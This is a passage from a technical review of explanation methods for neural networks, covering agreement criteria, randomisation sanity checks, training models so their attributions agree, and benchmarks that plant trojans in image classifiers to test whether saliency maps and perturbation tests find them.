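| EMR-1 | $d'(z_1, z_2) < \alpha \Rightarrow d(X(z_1), X(z_2)) < \delta$ | One method explains similar cases alike |
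| EMR-2 | $d'(z_1, z_2) > \alpha' \Rightarrow d(X(z_1), X(z_2)) > \delta'$ | One method explains different cases differently |

The same conditions apply to whole models if we replace the input-output pairs with two models. ER-2 and EMR-2 are meant to exclude methods that would agree regardless of what they were explaining. Schuster and Boge also offer weaker versions, which allow different cases to receive the same explanation as long as this is improbable.

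The methods must also measure the same thing. In the phone bill example, the gradient gives the price of one more unit and occlusion gives the cost of the month's usage, so we shouldn't expect them to agree.

Even a faithful method can fail EMR. When usage rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the bill rises only from 1 to 1.1, but the gradient for usage jumps from 0 to 10. Both gradients are correct, yet two similar cases get very different explanations. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, which violates EMR-2 even though the gradient describes the model perfectly. The weaker versions allow for such exceptions, but someone has to recognise them first.

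Schuster and Boge find their criteria at work in earlier criticisms of explanation methods:

- **ER-1:** Neely and colleagues found that methods such as LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.
- **EMR-1:** Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the input data and found that several kinds of saliency map changed, although the predictions did not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat this condition as the whole of robustness, which Schuster and Boge consider too narrow.
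- **EMR-2 for predictions:** Rudin presented two very different predictions with highly similar saliency maps.
- **EMR-2 for models:** Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some methods produced similar maps for trained and untrained networks.

The input shift in the Kindermans study can change an attribution without changing the network's score. Suppose one network computes $2x$ at $x = 1$, and another receives the same input with 1 added and computes $2x - 2$ at $x = 2$. Both scores are 2, but gradient times input gives 2 for the first network and 4 for the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same two values. If we also add 1 to the second network's baseline, integrated gradients gives 2 for both, so the inconsistency here comes from the choice of baseline.

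Schuster and Boge acknowledge that these studies show only that failures make explanations less trustworthy. It is still unknown how often explanations that meet both criteria are correct.

### How much a second method adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose we give a feature a 50 percent chance of being one that the network uses. A method flags 80 percent of the used features and 30 percent of the unused ones. If it flags this feature, the probability that the network uses it is

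$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.8}{0.5 \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot 0.3} = 0.73$$

If another method with the same rates makes its mistakes independently and also flags the feature, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.8^2}{0.5 \cdot 0.8^2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.3^2} = 0.88$$

A second method that merely copies the first adds nothing, and the probability stays at 0.73. Partial dependence leads to other results:

| How the second method relates to the first | Probability after both flag the feature |
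|---|---|
| Independent | 0.88 |
| Copies it for a random half of the features | 0.79 |
| Always copies it | 0.73 |
| Shares all its false alarms but misses used features independently | 0.68 |

In the last case, the second flag lowers the probability that the feature is used from 0.73 to 0.68. This happens because the second method flags every unused feature that the first method flagged, but only 80 percent of used features. The case is extreme, but it shows that agreement can be slight evidence against a feature being used if the methods share their false alarms.

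The result also depends on what fraction of the features the network uses. If it uses only one in 20, the probability that it uses a particular feature is 0.12 after one method flags that feature and 0.27 after two methods flag it independently. Two methods could therefore agree on a feature that the network probably ignores.

The calculation also shows why each method has to be sound by itself. If methods flag used and unused features equally often, agreement among any number of them does not change the probability that the network uses a flagged feature.

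### How independent are the methods?

Saliency maps and perturbation tests may fail in different situations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the failures of gradient methods to their reliance on local sensitivity, which may not match the effect of a larger change, and those of perturbation tests to baselines unlike anything in the training data. For example, the gradient for a saturated feature can be near zero even though occluding the feature changes the output. Occlusion with a grey patch can itself give a misleading result if the patch is unlike the training images, but this doesn't affect the gradient at the original image.

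But saliency maps and perturbation tests also share weaknesses. The gradient and single-feature occlusion both miss the two redundant smoke detectors. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and occlusion both give a black object a score of zero whether or not it matters, so their agreement is not evidence of whether the object matters.

Methods within a family usually have more in common. Neely and colleagues left pairs such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP out of their averages because the algorithms are similar, which biases agreement. These two had a correlation of 0.97 for the recurrent network on SST-2, but their agreement provides little independent evidence that either explanation is right.

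LIME and KernelSHAP use the same type of regression and often the same image regions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compared their maps before and after replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. For two of the networks, the edge directions in the maps still had a correlation of about 0.86, although the pixel rankings were no longer similar. Software had divided each photograph into regions using only the picture, so their outlines did not depend on the network. The correlation of 0.90 that Krishna and colleagues found between LIME and KernelSHAP on images also came from shared regions, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

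### Can agreement measure the quality of a method?

Researchers began judging methods by their agreement during a dispute about attention weights. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a language model's predictions, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. Neely and colleagues call this "agreement as evaluation" and reject it.

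Critics object that judging methods by their agreement assumes a single ideal ranking and treats methods as better the more closely they match it. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. Suppose a model decides that "the man is running" contradicts "the man is asleep". Replacing either "running" or "asleep" would remove the contradiction, so there is no good reason to rank one word above the other. Two methods that rank them in opposite orders disagree without either being wrong.

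Agreement would be an unreliable measure even if there were one true attribution. If two methods have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the truth, the correlation between them can be as low as

$$r_1r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

If two fairly accurate methods each have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.02. Two methods can also be perfectly correlated with each other and have no correlation with the truth. The level of agreement between methods is therefore not enough to tell whether either one is accurate.

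When two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, however, a large difference means that at least one estimate is inaccurate. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both meant to approximate Shapley values, but Neely and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.28 between them. They conclude that the methods are not necessarily wrong, merely not interchangeable. That conclusion is too generous if both methods target the same Shapley values with the same baseline.

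*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared explanations of ChatGPT's output produced by occlusion, LIME and ChatGPT itself. Every pair of explanations disagreed strongly, yet all scored about the same on tests of faithfulness. They may have been equally good, but the paper also considers that all may have been mediocre and that a much better explanation may exist.

Two explanations that score equally on one test may not be equally faithful in general. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The tests also conflict between attributions, which score every feature, and rationales, which only select a set of important ones. Replacing agreement between methods with a single faithfulness score therefore doesn't solve the problem.

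### Maps of untrained networks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned by comparing maps from trained and randomised networks. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. If a map looks the same for this network and the original, it can't explain what the original learned about the labels.

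The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, according to the paper. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps barely changed. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. But the results depended partly on how image similarity was measured. On one measure, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

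For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated. But the correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately.

Multiplication by the input explains the difference. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1), and compare gradients from a trained and a random network:

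| | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −3, 1, −2) | (−1, 1, −2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, 1, −2) | (0, 0, −2, 1) |
| Absolute value | (0, 0, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 1) |

The absolute values highlight the two bright pixels in both cases, and their rank correlation is 0.78, although the gradients have little in common. The correlation between the signed scores is −1, but it would average zero over many random gradients. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They warn that the results for images don't transfer directly to text.

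Edges can also appear without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. Within a uniform area, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different units are on, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map, even if the weights are random.

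Two saliency methods can therefore agree because both trace the outlines of the same object. We can check for this by applying Schuster and Boge's ER-2 to models. We compare method A's map of the trained network with method B's maps of the trained network and a randomised one. If A's map resembles both of B's maps equally closely, the agreement between the methods is not evidence about what the network learned. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies a similar control to integrated gradients on a weather model. It compares the trained model's maps with those of randomised models, and compares both sets of maps with the input.

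### Challenges to the randomisation tests

A method can also fail a randomisation test because the task is too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map and a map of an untrained network may both highlight it. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the centre.

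They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of an untrained network. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects in an untrained network but only the espresso in the trained one. The plain gradient did the same, so this test gave no reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

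These results are mostly example images from a few constructed tasks, but they refute the idea that guided backpropagation always ignores the trained model. They don't make its maps much more useful for ordinary photographs. If an untrained network would produce the same map, the map can't show what training added, even if it highlights the right object.

A more fundamental objection is that the test rewards noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, one of the measures used to compare the maps. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position, the index multiplies a comparison of their average values by a comparison of their patterns. The second factor is

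$$\frac{C + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{C + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero, so this factor and the whole index are close to zero as long as the variances are much larger than $C$. An attribution of pure noise therefore passes the test with an excellent score. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may be one reason they do well.

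Binder and colleagues also argue that faithful maps should stay partly the same when some layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the lake affect the output. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. They found that a ResNet-34's scores before and after such a change were clearly correlated, so its explanations should be similar too.

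In one set of experiments, the randomisation test conflicted with an occlusion test. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the randomisation test, but much better on the occlusion test. These results show that passing a randomisation test is not enough to rank one method above another. They don't show which test is right, because covering parts of an image can produce inputs unlike any the network has seen.

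These objections help to interpret a small test in *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop disease. The table shows the rank correlation between a network's original maps and those after randomisation, averaged over 40 images:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
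| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map reflects low-level image structure and not what the classifier learned. But the correlation falls sharply when the earlier blocks lose their learned weights, so the map must depend on those weights. The results fit at least as well with Binder and colleagues' explanation that SmoothGrad mainly reflects features the lower layers learned, and that these features remain when the upper layers change.

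The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, but the most important tenth of the image in each map overlapped by only 0.109, about what we would expect by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. It is 0.99 even for the scores (1, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1), which are in opposite orders. Relying on it could also make two methods appear to agree when they don't.

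A map's appearance isn't enough to show whether an explanation is right either. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes masks that look like the output of an edge detector but depend on the trained network. The regions selected before and after full randomisation had an average overlap of only 0.042.

Researchers now often treat randomisation as one test among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its known shortcomings. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists a revised version by Hedström and colleagues that averages results over noisy copies of the input, which should reduce the advantage of noisy methods. A failure is still a good reason to look for a cause in the input, the task or the unchanged layers before trusting the map.

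### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Developers can also increase agreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a reward for agreement to the usual training objective. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big(\mu\, s(a, b) + (1-\mu)\, p(a, b)\big)$$

Here, $\ell_{\text{task}}$ measures prediction errors, $a$ and $b$ are two attributions, and $s$ and $p$ are their Spearman and Pearson correlations. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. The plus sign before $\lambda$ in the paper is presumably a misprint, because it would reward disagreement.

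Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small networks on three tables with six or seven columns and rewarded agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that these methods put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective, it rose from 56 to 79 percent. On electricity price data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the networks still did better than linear models on all three tables.

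The explanations agree more because the model has changed, and they may be no more faithful to the new model than the old explanations were to the old one. If we replaced the phone bill's threshold with a constant price per unit, most of the methods would agree about what usage contributes, but the bill would be wrong. The original gradient already faithfully described the price of another unit.

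Some evidence suggests that the training made the networks simpler in this way. As the weight on agreement increased, the networks' outputs became closer to linear. But simplicity doesn't fully explain the improved agreement, since weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also made the networks more linear but barely improved agreement.

Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data to check whether the explanations had become uninformative. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these columns among its top five features in 11.8 percent of cases with ordinary training and 9.1 percent with training for agreement. The rate with ordinary training was highest for SmoothGrad on data from a bank's marketing campaign, where training for agreement reduced it from 43.1 percent to below 1 percent.

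This is good evidence that the methods didn't just agree on nonsense. But it doesn't show whether they ranked the useful columns correctly. The rates may also have fallen because the new networks relied less on the random numbers. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct attributions to compare against and that more agreement doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable.

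Two methods can also agree perfectly while both miss a feature. In the earlier example of a backup signal, the gradient and integrated gradients give identical scores, and both give the backup zero. Training the model for agreement would not correct this, because the scores already match. High agreement is weaker evidence if it was the goal of training, so an auditor should ask whether the developer trained the model for it.

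### Stability of a model and a method together

Agreement over time raises similar problems. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that researchers can't call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, when more of its layers adapt to the X-rays.

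They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so corrected mistakes could not explain the changes. The table shows the overlap between the highlighted regions at the two stages, where 1 means they are identical:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

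LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both related to Grad-CAM, but InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 did with Grad-CAM++. The paper calls this a complete reversal, which is an exaggeration because ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. The difference between the methods was largest for COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

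The results support the claim that stability depends on the method, but not the paper's advice to prefer networks like DenseNet201 when explanations matter. DenseNet201's stability scores for LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are almost equal, but each score compares a method's maps with earlier maps from the same method. The two methods could be equally stable while highlighting different parts of the lungs.

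Stability isn't necessarily desirable either. Fine-tuning changes the network, and if the network begins to rely on different evidence, a faithful map should change too. An edge detector, which ignores the network, would score a perfect 1 on this test. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they measured consistency, not correctness.

Elangovan and Ting recommend that papers on the stability or faithfulness of explanations report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and that makers of medical AI name their explanation method when they apply for approval. Their own comparison follows this advice only weakly, because LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both weight a layer's feature maps by their gradients. A perturbation test would have been a more independent check, and they suggest adding one in future work.

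## Do combined methods find planted faults better than single methods?

No published test appears to show that combining a saliency map with a perturbation test finds more planted faults than using either alone with the same computation. The closest result is from a 2023 benchmark, where people did best when they saw images from nine methods at once. But the margin was not statistically significant, and none of the nine methods was a saliency map or a perturbation test. Other studies scored methods one at a time, and their results suggest that some methods catch different faults.

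### Why researchers plant faults

A planted fault is an error that researchers deliberately train into a network. For example, they can paste a green star onto photographs of wallets, label those photographs "orangutan" and train the network on them. They then know that the star makes the network call a wallet an orangutan, so they can mark an explanation as right only if it highlights the star.

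The researchers still have to check that the network learned the fault. They can run a perturbation test, adding the star to new photographs and counting how often the network's answer changes. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because networks tend to learn them as unusually strong associations.

### Twelve trojans and 16 attribution methods

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50. A trojan is a trained-in association between a trigger and a wrong output. There were four of each type:

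| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Jaguar fur makes it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

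They first tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans, using ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG19. For each of 100 photographs with a patch, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the attribution and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They used an edge detector for comparison.

Of the ten gradient-based methods, only the plain gradient beat the edge detector on average. Five of the six perturbation methods did, and occlusion was the only method of either kind that beat it consistently. These results favour perturbation tests over saliency maps, but the task suited occlusion because each trigger was a single block of the image. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion works less well for very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

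A faithful map can also score poorly. The patch covered about 8 percent of the image. If the network relied on only a quarter of the patch, a map that highlighted exactly that quarter would have a correlation of 0.48 with the mask.

These tests didn't include any combination of the 16 methods. They also gave every method a photograph that contained the trigger, which an investigator looking for an unknown fault may not have.

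### Showing people nine methods at once

Feature synthesis methods don't need such a photograph. They generate or assemble images that push the network towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the trigger will appear in them. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own, and for each trojan they kept each method's ten most effective images.

They then asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from the images. Each question had eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw the images from each of the nine methods, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. No single method helped people identify the trigger more than half the time, and no method worked for the style trojans.

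The group that saw all the images did best overall. For any one trojan, a group's 100 answers give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so two groups would have to differ by about 14 points before we could reasonably rule out chance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the overall margin was not significant but still recommend using several methods together.

The comparison was also unequal because the tenth group saw up to 90 images per question instead of 10, and producing them required running all nine methods. To find out whether variety helps, we would have to compare ten images from a mixture of methods with ten from the best one. Even a clear win would be weak evidence about saliency maps and perturbation tests, because the study combined only synthesis methods.

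### What the 2024 competition added

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same benchmark. Entrants had to beat the 2023 record of 49 percent correct answers. Yun's team did so with an improved synthesis method, but style trojans remained unsolved.

Entrants could also try to identify four secret natural-feature trojans. Two entries, from Yun's team and from Nicolson, found all four:

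| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nicolson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, "Christmas tree" |
| Moore and colleagues | Yes | No, "basket" | Yes | Yes |
| Nguyen | Yes | No, "barrel" | No, "white dog" | No, "boxing gloves" |

Nicolson's method uses gradients to estimate how strongly a class score responds to a concept such as "carrot". Both winning entries also compared the faulty network with a normal one, which an investigator may not have.

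The third and fourth entries together contain all four correct answers, but they conflict over the carrot and the potted plant. A perturbation test might have settled which guess was right, for example by adding a carrot and then a basket to photographs and counting the network's mistakes, but the competition didn't score combinations of methods. The report says that ensembles tend to outperform individual methods, but cites only the 2023 result, which was not significant.

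### Networks with known bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested saliency maps and perturbation methods on the same bugs. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after placing every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background.

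They compared each attribution with two masks, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The first mask gave all the credit to the background. The second weighted that mask by the method's own attribution for the background without the animal:

| Method | First mask | Second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
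| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients over noisy copies) | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from both masks that the methods identified the background. That is reasonable for most of the methods, but VarGrad scored best on the second mask and almost worst on the first. The second mask mainly measures consistency, so an edge detector would probably do well on it too, because it marks the same bamboo stems whether or not a dog is present. Neither LIME nor KernelSHAP had a clear advantage over the gradient methods.

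The methods were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, then compared attributions for the same image from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its incorrect label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

In one study, 54 people rated whether they would recommend a network for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When shown gradient maps, participants gave a median rating of 4 to a normal network and 2 to one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both networks. For the other bugs, participants rejected the faulty networks mainly because of their wrong predictions, not their maps.

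### Hidden tags, stripes and blur

Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations can reveal a fault that nobody suspects (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

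To confirm each fault, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85 percent of its answers switched to the target class, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did. They then compared four kinds of saliency map with a mask of the tag. A useful method should highlight the tag in the faulty network but not in the normal one:

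| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag in both the normal and the faulty networks. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault, whereas adding the tag and counting how many answers change separates the two kinds of network easily. The maps are most useful for deciding what to test, as with the horse classifier. But they can't help with that if they miss the signal, and all four methods struggled with the blur.

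The researchers also compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of images without the signal. For hand X-rays with the tag, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to an unknown fault. The similarity for the first three methods is low, but the main results don't show how similar the maps of two normal networks would be, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the fault or from ordinary variation in training. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may detect unknown faults.

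In a study with 200 people, none of the three kinds of explanation led participants to reject the faulty network unless they were warned about possible false signals. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which may reflect some doubt but was not a rejection. Among participants who were warned, only those who saw concept-based explanations rejected the network.

### Two methods that caught different faults

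Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, measured ordinary variation directly. They compared 24 faulty ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting point. For each image, they calculated

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the tested network's map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between two normal maps}}$$

A method detected a fault if the faulty network's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every normal network. All five methods detected faults in most of the ten networks whose training had been changed drastically, for example by adding heavy noise to the images. The other 14 networks had subtler faults: backdoors (also called trojans), false cues printed on training images, a missing class or blurred faces.

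One of the five methods, Caricatures, is a synthesis method that draws what a layer of the network responds to in an image. The table converts the published detection rates into numbers of networks and adds a combination that Denain and Steinhardt did not test:

| Method | Backdoors (6) | False cues (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) | Total (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
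| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients or Caricatures | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

An investigator who accepted an alarm from either integrated gradients or Caricatures would have found ten subtle faults, three more than with Caricatures alone. With two other distance measures, the pair would have found at least nine. This is the clearest sign in these studies that combining methods can help, but the pair consists of a saliency method and a synthesis method, not a perturbation test. Two saliency methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, would together have found at least eight.

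Accepting an alarm from either method also allows more false alarms. If a new normal network were equally likely to have any rank among 13, one method would flag it with probability 1/13, and at least one of two methods would flag it with probability up to 2/13. A fair test would use a stricter threshold for the pair. The amount of computation differed too, since Caricatures took 512 optimisation steps for each of seven layers, or 3,584 per image.

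Integrated gradients detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary images. But when Denain and Steinhardt mixed in images containing the trigger, the method gave those images a higher anomaly score than the ordinary ones 94 to 99 percent of the time. Finding an image that contains the trigger may therefore be harder than explaining it.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies with planted faults still score each method separately. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) compares LIME, integrated gradients and a method called HTA on text classifiers with planted shortcuts. HTA and LIME both separated shortcuts from other text better than integrated gradients did. HTA needed one forward pass, while LIME needed 3,000. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants an image shortcut at four rates and checks whether each method's scores for the real concepts fall as the network relies more on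 the shortcut. With only four rates, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

Other work tests combinations but not planted faults. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined gradient estimates for the connections in language models with edge pruning, which searches for a small set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour. The table shows how far the resulting circuits were from the full model in three cases, as reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), where lower is better:

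| Combination | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gradient estimates | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Three gradient estimates and edge pruning | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

By this measure, adding edge pruning clearly helped in only one case, and it required more computation. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) is closer to the question because it tests whether attributions add information to a perturbation measurement. But it measures how well the attributions predict the effects of other image changes, such as replacing a texture, not whether they find a fault.

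### The missing experiment

A 2021 paper, *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, already called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. With such a collection, researchers could compare a combination with its parts as follows:

1. Train many faulty networks and normal counterparts, and confirm each fault by adding its trigger. Include redundant triggers and triggers that work only together, since these are the cases in which single methods should fail.
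2. Give every approach the same computing time per image. This matters because costs vary widely. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a RISE map took 6.34 seconds and an extremal perturbation 33.50 seconds on the same graphics card.
3. Let the saliency method spend the whole budget on more gradients, the perturbation test spend it on more masks, and the combination divide it between the two. Tune all three on separate networks.
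4. Add a control in which an edge detector replaces the saliency map. If this combination does equally well, the gradients contributed nothing.
5. Set the same false alarm rate on the normal networks, then count the faults each approach finds, including any that only the combination finds.

For example, suppose an image has 49 regions and two of them contain redundant triggers, so the output changes only if we cover both. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, integrated gradients with 50 points takes as much as 150 forward passes. Testing the intact image and all 45 pairs among the ten highest-ranked regions adds 46 more, for a total of 196.

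With the same amount of compute, a search without gradients could test 195 of the 1,176 possible pairs, a 17 percent chance of including the right one. The combination is better than this search if integrated gradients ranks both triggers in its top ten more than 17 percent of the time. But covering many regions at once, as RISE does, might find the triggers faster than testing pairs, so the comparison should also allow that strategy for the perturbation test.

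The experiment would also need more than 12 faults to detect a moderate advantage. Only faults that one approach finds and the other misses help to distinguish them. Even if the combination found every one of these, there would need to be at least six for a significant result in a two-sided sign test at the 5 percent level.

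## How can a disagreement be resolved when the truth is unknown?

Outside experiments with planted faults, we rarely know which of two conflicting explanations is right. Checking whether the two methods measure the same thing is a more useful first step than the usual remedy of scoring both with a test of faithfulness, because these tests often conflict too. Some disagreements disappear once both methods explain the same score with the same features and baseline. The rest remain because the methods measure different things, and then we can directly test the change the user is asking about.

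### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test measures how quickly the score falls as we remove the features an explanation ranks highest:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with its baseline value and record the model's score.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the score against the share of features removed and calculate the area under the curve. A smaller area is better.

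The insertion test starts from the baseline, often a blurred image, and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

In the phone bill example, occlusion ranks the basic charge first and the gradient ranks usage first. The tests give these results:

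| Order | Bill during deletion | Area | Bill during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic charge first (occlusion) | 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.325 | 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.775 |
| Usage first (gradient) | 1.1, 1, 0 | 0.775 | 0, 0.1, 1.1 | 0.325 |

Occlusion scores better than the gradient on both tests, although the gradient correctly gives the effect of adding one more unit. The comparison is circular because the deletion test sets features to zero, as occlusion does. When both use the same baseline, removing the feature with the highest occlusion score always causes the largest drop at the first step. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* goes further and directly optimises the areas under the test curves, so a good result on them is weak evidence that its explanations are faithful in any other sense. The paper does evaluate with two kinds of perturbation and measures how that choice affects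 the scores.

The altered inputs are also unlike the training data. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, points out that removing scattered pixels creates fine patterns that tend to ruin a network's performance wherever they are. A fall in the score may then be weak evidence that the removed pixels mattered. She removes pixels until the network's answer changes, then, as a control, repeats the test using a map that the same method produced for a different image. If the image's own map is informative, removing its top pixels should change the answer sooner than removing the other map's top pixels.

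The control doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline that Brunke and colleagues illustrated with the flamingo. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods under deletion and insertion varied with the baseline.

### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Decker and colleagues minimised to choose their weights, also tests the size of the scores. Its general form allows any change $I$ to the input, not only the blurring of a region, and averages the squared error of the changes in score that the attribution $\phi$ predicts:

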